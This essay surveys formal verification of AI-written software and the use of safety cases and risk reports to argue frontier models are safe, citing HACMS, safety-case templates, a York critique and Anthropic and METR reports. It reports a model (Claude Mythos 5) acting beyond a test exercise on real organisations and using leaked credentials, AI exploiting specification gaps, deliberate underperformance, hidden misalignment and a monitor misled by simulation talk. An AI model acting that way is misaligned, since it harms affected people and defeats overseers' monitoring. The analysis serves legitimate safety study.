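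DARPA's influence on the new plan is well documented. In the November interview, Dalrymple proposed a verified firewall for infrastructure such as water systems and air traffic control, and cited HACMS as proof that verified software can be "meaningfully secure". Ammann cites HACMS as the precedent for starting with cybersecurity, and her reading list includes the papers on HACMS, seL4 and CompCert. She argues that HACMS showed what was possible, but that proof had scaled badly with system size, and that AI might now change this. Under a 2026 funding call, some teams were to build and verify critical components and others were to attack them, much as in HACMS.

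Kathleen Fisher, who started HACMS, became ARIA's chief executive in February 2026. According to ARIA, she had led the DARPA office responsible for information technology, which had more than 50 programs and a budget of $500 million. In ARIA's *100 days in* (2026), she called formal methods "in some ways, the epitome of trust" but really hard to work with, and said Safeguarded AI was trying to combine their strengths with those of AI. ARIA stopped the machine-learning phase after choosing her but before she arrived. Her move confirms the connection with DARPA, but it does not show that she caused the change of course.

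### When AI writes the proofs

The new plan depends on AI that can write proofs cheaply, and such AI existed by autumn 2026. On October 18, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. By the next day the proof was in Lean, a language in which a small program called a kernel checks every step. In 2024 Omohundro had relayed a forecast that AI would match people with doctorates at proving theorems by 2026, and he was right to take it seriously.

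Dalrymple and colleagues had expected to need a specially trained prover that knew mathematics and computer science but almost nothing about the outside world, so that it could not learn to seek power. Instead, the proofs came from a laboratory building general-purpose models. Users can still rely on a proof from a model they don't trust, because the kernel rejects any step that does not follow. They need to trust only the kernel and the statement it checked.

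In mathematics, the statement to be proved is usually short, and experts have discussed it for years. This is less often true of software specifications. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, a talk with the same title as Goldhaber and Omohundro's essay, reported AI's success rates at writing a program together with a proof that it was correct. The rates were 82 percent in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44 percent in Rust and 27 percent in Lean. Those figures are a year old, and a high success rate is useful only if the specifications are right.

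Suppose a programmer asks an AI for a program to sort a list, and specifies that each number in the output must be at least as large as the one before it. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a kernel will accept a proof that it does. The specification should also have required the output to contain exactly the same numbers as the input. Dalrymple pointed out that a kernel is harder to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. But an AI that looks for the easiest way to succeed can exploit a gap in the specification as well as a gap in the tests.

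Ammann therefore expects trust to concentrate in specifications and assumptions, and the program funds ways for people to examine them. A tool might show the programmer the empty list before anyone relies on the proof. Reviewers could still have too much to read. At seL4's ratio of specification to code, a million-line program would need a specification of more than 300,000 lines. Reviewers could instead check a few short properties, such as seL4's rule against unauthorized changes to data, but they would then know nothing about the program's other behavior.

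Dickson conceded in 2024 that AI would probably help with proofs, but he expected the hardest problems to be in modeling and specification. The proofs of autumn 2026 therefore do not refute his view.

### Proofs about a model and proofs about its output

None of these results is a proof about the AI that produced it. The local smoothing proof shows that a theorem is true, and it would be just as valid if the model that wrote it were planning to deceive people. To prove that the model will not deceive, researchers would have to define deception and then verify a network far larger than current tools can handle.

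In the discussion of his essay with Goldhaber, Omohundro proposed a way around the problem of size. An AI should write a program or a simple controller for each dangerous task, along with a proof that it is safe. Only that program or controller should act, so the network itself would not need a proof. Another talk, *Provably Safe AI*, gave a small example. Researchers had trained a network to add numbers and used an automated tool to turn the method it had learned into Python code. They then proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, not just those in the training data. The proof doesn't cover the network, so the guarantee holds only for people who run the code.

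A new model can write programs for the same specification, and the same kernel can check them, so this approach also avoids the objection that a proof about one network does not apply to the next. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore expected the cost per system to fall, whereas developers have to pay for a thorough set of evaluations again with each model.

But people use AI mostly for tasks that nobody can write as a verified program. One commenter thought Omohundro's rule would make AI hopelessly uncompetitive if it applied to every potentially dangerous use. Hatfield-Dodds welcomed verified software but expected machine learning to remain better at many tasks, whose risks would still need attention. He also doubted that people would use AI only to make tools. Anyone can turn such a system into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action to take next and connecting its answers to a robot.

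Investors are putting some money into verified software. Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent* that the London startup had raised $2.2 million for a tool that searches for proofs that software obeys its safety rules. Tallinn had earlier led an investment in Anthropic, a frontier AI laboratory.

Verified software could limit the damage from a misbehaving model, whatever its motives, but only if the attack breaks a rule in the specification. Claude Mythos 5 entered the security company's database with leaked credentials, so even a database fully proven to enforce its access rules would have let it in.

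## Safety cases reach frontier AI, 2024 to 2026

Nobody can yet prove that a frontier model is safe, and no practical number of failure-free tests can show that it almost never fails. A developer who wants to release one has to combine several kinds of incomplete evidence. In 2024, AI researchers proposed doing this with safety cases, which British nuclear operators and military contractors had been writing for decades.

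*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer can make for a model's safety into four kinds. The simplest is inability, the argument that the model could not cause a catastrophe, but developers lose it as their models improve. If the model could cause one, the developer can argue that control measures would stop it, or that the model is trustworthy and would not do harm. For much more powerful systems, the developer could defer to credible AI advisers.

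That October, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) proposed using safety cases in both company policy and government regulation in *Safety cases for frontier AI*. They cited the 2007 edition of the Ministry of Defence's standard 00-56 for their definition of a safety case. They thought developers could already write rudimentary cases, but that cases for future systems would probably require significant research breakthroughs.

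The idea spread quickly. Britain's AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute) adopted safety cases as a research agenda in 2024 and helped write templates for them. Anthropic and Google DeepMind brought safety cases into their safety frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the science led by Yoshua Bengio, took its definition of a safety case from the two 2024 papers.

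The link to defense is unusually well documented here. Besides the citation of the standard, the institute's first template acknowledges feedback from Robin Bloomfield and credits earlier templates for autonomous vehicles, which he and his colleagues wrote with sponsorship from Britain's defense laboratory. But defense was one source among several, since Clymer and colleagues justified the method by its use in six British industries, most of them civil.

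### Drawing an argument

Engineers usually draw a safety case as a tree, with the main claim at the top. In Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) notation, a claim is a statement about the world, evidence is material such as test results, and an argument explains why the items below a claim support it.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) mostly uses two kinds of argument. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, so that "no unacceptable cyber risk" becomes a separate claim for each type of attack. Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something similar, so that "the model cannot find flaws in a power company's software" might become "the model fails these puzzles about finding flaws". Each step also needs a side-claim to justify it, such as that the listed attacks are the only ones that matter, or that the puzzles resemble the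 power company's software.

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) uses the terms "goals" for claims, "strategies" for arguments and "solutions" for evidence. It has separate symbols for context, assumptions and justifications, so its diagrams hold more information and take longer to learn. Timothy Kelly set out GSN in his 1999 doctoral thesis at the University of York. By 2014, about three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case that used GSN. Goemans and colleagues chose Claims Arguments Evidence (CAE) because newcomers find it easier to read.

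### The cyber inability argument

The template is for a developer who wants to argue that a model is too weak at hacking to be dangerous, even without safeguards. Its top claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk if released. Under most claims, the template lists "defeaters", which are reasons that step of the argument might fail.

| Step | Claim | Support | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
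| Types of attack | Neither conventional nor novel attacks pose an unacceptable risk | The tests below for conventional attacks; monitoring and emergency plans for novel ones | Harm comes too fast to stop, or the company won't withdraw a profitable model |
| Scenario | The model cannot raise a "technical non-expert" to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" in attacks on critical infrastructure | Outside experts' review of the chosen scenarios | Governments keep some attack methods secret, so the developer overlooks them |
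| Stand-in tasks | Low scores on two sets of hacking puzzles show that the scenario is no concern | Experiments with people at each skill level; expert opinion | The developer picks puzzles that the model does badly on, or separate scores hide what skills can do in combination |
| Result | The model scored below the threshold | Test records and independent review | Someone ran or interpreted the tests wrongly |
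| Elicitation | The testers brought out the most the model can do | Records of their methods; extra training on similar tasks | Attackers have better data or techniques, or the model deliberately underperforms |

The non-expert in the scenario might be a data analyst or an engineer with little knowledge of security. An apprentice has one to three years of professional experience. Both have up to $1,000 and several weeks, so the only question is whether the model can make up for the difference in skill. Suppose non-experts with a search engine solve 10 percent of the puzzles and apprentices solve 35 percent. The claim would hold if non-experts using the model solved 20 percent, but not if they solved 40 percent.

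Goemans and colleagues tell developers to test at least the easiest dangerous scenarios, because a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This is plausible but not certain, since a model might save an expert a month of work even if a beginner could not follow its suggestions.

The template gives no number for acceptable risk. Goemans and colleagues thought that nobody could reliably connect test scores to such a number, and that offering one would suggest more rigor than the field had. They also treated each claim as either true or false, and left probabilities to later researchers. One path through the template depends on about ten claims that could turn out false. If each is 95 percent likely to be true and they are independent, the chance that all ten hold is 0.95¹⁰, or only about 60 percent. Dijkstra made the same kind of calculation for programs with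 many components.

By 2026 developers could hardly argue that the most capable models were too weak at hacking to matter. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the institute tested Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking puzzle of the type the template recommends and deliberately gave it internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations. The case for releasing such a model has to depend on safeguards, which were off during the test, and on how the model tends to behave.

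### A critique from safety engineering

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) wrote *Clear, Compelling Arguments* at the University of York, where Kelly had worked on GSN. They want AI developers to use safety cases, but think alignment researchers have borrowed the name and left out much of the method. The 2024 papers justified safety cases by their record in dangerous industries, but that record is no longer a reason to use safety cases if AI researchers adopt none of the techniques behind it.

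Their main objection is that AI safety cases start too late. In the older practice, engineers begin the case when they begin the design and keep revising it until the system goes out of service. They list what could go wrong, change the design to remove or reduce each danger, and record who accepted the remaining risk. The AI papers mostly argue that a finished model is safe to release because tests found nothing bad enough to stop it. Feakins and colleagues point out that an airliner is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, not because the test flights didn't crash.

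The objection now applies less to the laboratories than to the papers. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, has a section on monitoring the tasks and data during training. But this evidence is mainly about whether training went wrong, and does not show that anyone chose a safer design over a more convenient one. With Mythos 5, Anthropic chose the more convenient design over the safer one. It released the version trained without exercises in accepting impossible tasks because employees found that version more usable. A safety case covering the model's whole life would have required someone to explain beforehand why that choice was safe enough.

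One weakness of the comparison with airliners is that nobody can calculate what a change in training data will do to a model's aims, whereas an engineer can calculate roughly what a thicker propeller blade will do when it hits a bird. A complete record of careful decisions may therefore still not justify claiming a low probability of failure. Feakins and colleagues sketch a GSN argument covering two dangers, deceptive models and help with weapons of mass destruction, with evidence from development, release and later monitoring. They also mention a training method that cut the risk of scheming from over 10 percent to under 1 percent, and suggest that a developer might accept the remaining risk, although a failure rate just under 1 percent would be enormous by aviation standards.

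They also object to the template's branch on novel attacks, where the claim is that the system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack. Goemans and colleagues attach evidence directly to this claim without explaining why it supports the claim. The evidence consists of monitoring, a procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency plan for taking the model offline.

This objection is too strict as a general rule, because the York researchers' own diagram also attaches evidence directly to its lowest goals. That does no harm when the claim is narrow, such as "the model solved 12 percent of the puzzles". But "no risk of a novel attack" is very broad, and writing out the missing argument shows that the evidence supports a different claim, that the developer would notice a novel attack and stop it before it did much damage. The template's own defeaters cast doubt on that claim, since the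 harm might come too fast and the company has strong reasons not to switch off its product. So the objection is right about this branch, where the reasoning is flawed as well as the notation.

Feakins and colleagues object, less convincingly, to a "national security safety case" because safety and security have historically been separate fields. Unlike an aircraft's fuel system, a hostile user will look for gaps in a safety case, and a deceptive model might too, so AI developers need arguments that account for an opponent. Defense researchers had already written some, including assurance cases, generated with the HACMS air team's Resolute tool, about whether an attacker could command a drone.

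Clymer and colleagues had suggested that reviewers read a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. The York researchers reply that the Ministry of Defence considered replacing safety cases with risk cases, not using both, and rejected the idea. Their reply corrects the history, but it does not show that reading the opposing argument is a bad idea.

They also find extinction hard to fit into the usual engineering measure of risk, which combines the probability of a harm with its severity. If the severity is infinite, even a negligible probability gives an infinite risk. They suggest the British rule that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets an operator stop when further precautions would cost grossly more than they are worth. But if the harm is infinite, any reduction in its probability is worth an infinite amount, so no precaution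 costs too much. To apply the rule, somebody still has to choose a finite value for the harm or a limit on its probability.

### Greenblatt's objection

The York researchers want AI developers to follow the safety case format more closely, but Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks the format itself may damage people's reasoning, because someone who has to write a safety case starts from the conclusion that the model is safe and looks for support. He expects this to be worse at an AI company, which would very likely proceed even if it couldn't make a good case, putting staff under pressure to write a flattering one. He would prefer a "risk report", reviewed by outsiders with no stake in the company, that collects the important evidence on both sides, including incidents and employees' views.

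Greenblatt discusses a good reply, that a safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer. If evidence is scarce and the company controls most of it, a risk report may contain no compelling evidence of danger, and people will take that as permission to proceed. If the company has to argue for safety and cannot, the natural conclusion is that it should wait. Greenblatt agrees that the burden should be on developers, but he doubts that a weak safety case would prompt anyone to act, and he expects companies simply to write bad ones. He still wants them to say when they can no longer argue convincingly that their models are safe.

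Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case already collects evidence about risk throughout development, and that Greenblatt is describing "paper safety", a known way of doing safety cases badly. Their reply defends the method but not the way companies are likely to use it. Those responsible for the Nimrod's safety case produced paper safety despite having a mature standard and an independent adviser. An AI company that depends on frequent releases has at least as strong a motive to produce it.

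### Anthropic's risk reports

Like safety cases, Anthropic's risk reports argue for a conclusion through numbered claims. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published a pilot report in October 2025 to practice for requirements that the company's safety policy might later impose. They concluded that the risk of Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 contributing substantially to a later catastrophe through its own misaligned actions was very low but not fully negligible. METR received drafts with and without redactions for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), so its evaluators could see material withheld from the public.

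Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, shows the structure most clearly. It makes three main claims: experience with earlier models and the incentives in training give little reason to expect dangerous goals, an alignment assessment found none, and the model was not capable of undermining that assessment. The third claim supports the second, because good behavior in a test is evidence of good aims only if the model could not have fooled the testers. The argument that the model is trustworthy therefore depends on the argument that it could not undermine the assessment, which gets weaker with each more capable model.

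METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the report generally represented its evidence clearly, though further analysis would improve some parts. METR was more critical of Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), the company's first to cover several types of risk. It reviewed the section on AI that automates AI research and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR doubted the survey evidence because its own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. It also thought the argument overlooked the danger that AI might greatly speed up research before it could fully automate it.

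In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. The change suggests that such documents can reach conclusions the company would not want to hear. Anthropic also said it had no plans to release its strongest internal model, known as Model 2, but it did not slow development overall.

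The misalignment section of the August *Risk Report* makes eight claims, which depend on quite different kinds of evidence.

| Claim | What it mainly depends on |
|---|---|
| 1. The models probably can't do much in secret | Behavior: what models have managed to hide in tests and in use |
| 2. Known misalignment will do little harm | Behavior so far, and judgment about how bad it could get |
| 3. Severe misalignment that is always present but unknown is very unlikely | Behavior of these and earlier models, and a review of the training process |
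| 4. Misalignment that appears only in some situations will do little harm | The same evidence, with more judgment |
| 5. Staff would probably prevent a catastrophe from the types in claims 2 and 4 | Process: monitoring, restricted access and code review |
| 6. They would be somewhat likely to prevent one from the type in claim 3 | Process and judgment |
| 7. The list of ways things could go wrong is good enough | Expert judgment |
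| 8. Deliberate sabotage of a model's training is a low risk | Judgment about how hard it is and who would try |

None of the eight is a claim about the models' internals. Interpretability can still contribute through the alignment assessment, as it did with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Much of the argument depends on claim 1. Several later claims have the form "we looked for serious misalignment and did not find it", which is weak evidence if a model can hide its misalignment. Anthropic lists this possibility first among its limitations. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, and the value of that review depends on claim 1 too.

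Part of claim 5 can be checked against the Mythos 5 attack. Anthropic reasons that a misaligned model used inside the company would probably make several harmful attempts, that many of them would happen where monitors are watching, that a monitor would catch at least one, and that staff would then respond. If a monitor catches a fraction q of attempts and the model makes k independent attempts, the chance of catching at least one is

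1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

Over five attempts, a monitor that catches half of them has a 97 percent chance of catching at least one, while a monitor that catches 1 percent has about a 5 percent chance. The monitor that Anthropic tested on the attack caught roughly half of the attempts, but only about 1 percent when it also read the model's reasoning. Its misses were not independent, because the same talk of a simulation kept misleading it, so further attempts would have raised the chance of a catch by less than the formula suggests.

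Claims about process can also be wrong for mundane reasons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes another disclosure in the August report. For about eleven months, until April 2026, filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations. The discovery led Anthropic to downgrade a verdict it had published in February. Because the fault was outside the model, no test of the model would have revealed it, and someone had to check whether the filters were on.

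### Who can reject the argument

Under Britain's 1992 offshore safety regulations, the regulator had to accept an operator's safety case before work on a platform could start. No outsider has that power over Anthropic's reports. The company writes the argument, judges it and decides whether to release the model. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to represent the public interest, may ask for an external review of the August report but had not done so.

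Outside reviewers work under terms set by the company. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but did not, and it made no redactions. However, readers who see only published reviews cannot know whether a company has ever vetoed one.

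Evaluators' access has since improved. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR would have access like an employee's, and said that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive private data, METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic was entitled to redact confidential information from the review. METR could publish its disagreement but could not make Anthropic act on it.

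METR has also tried writing the assessment itself. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) presents a pilot study of the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part. This partly answers Greenblatt's objection, since an outside author has less reason to start from the conclusion that everything is safe, but the study still depended on the companies agreeing to take part.

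California's SB 53, as signed in September 2025, requires parts of a safety case but not the full method. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved. The law mainly requires disclosure, and developers do not have to persuade anyone that a model is safe enough.

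The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives companies one way to show compliance. Companies that sign it send the EU's AI Office a report on each model that explains why the risks are acceptable and states the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Assurance researchers call such conditions defeaters. The code also generally calls for independent outside evaluation. Companies can release a model without the office's approval, but under the act's timetable the European Commission has been able since August 2026 to fine developers and order a model off the market.
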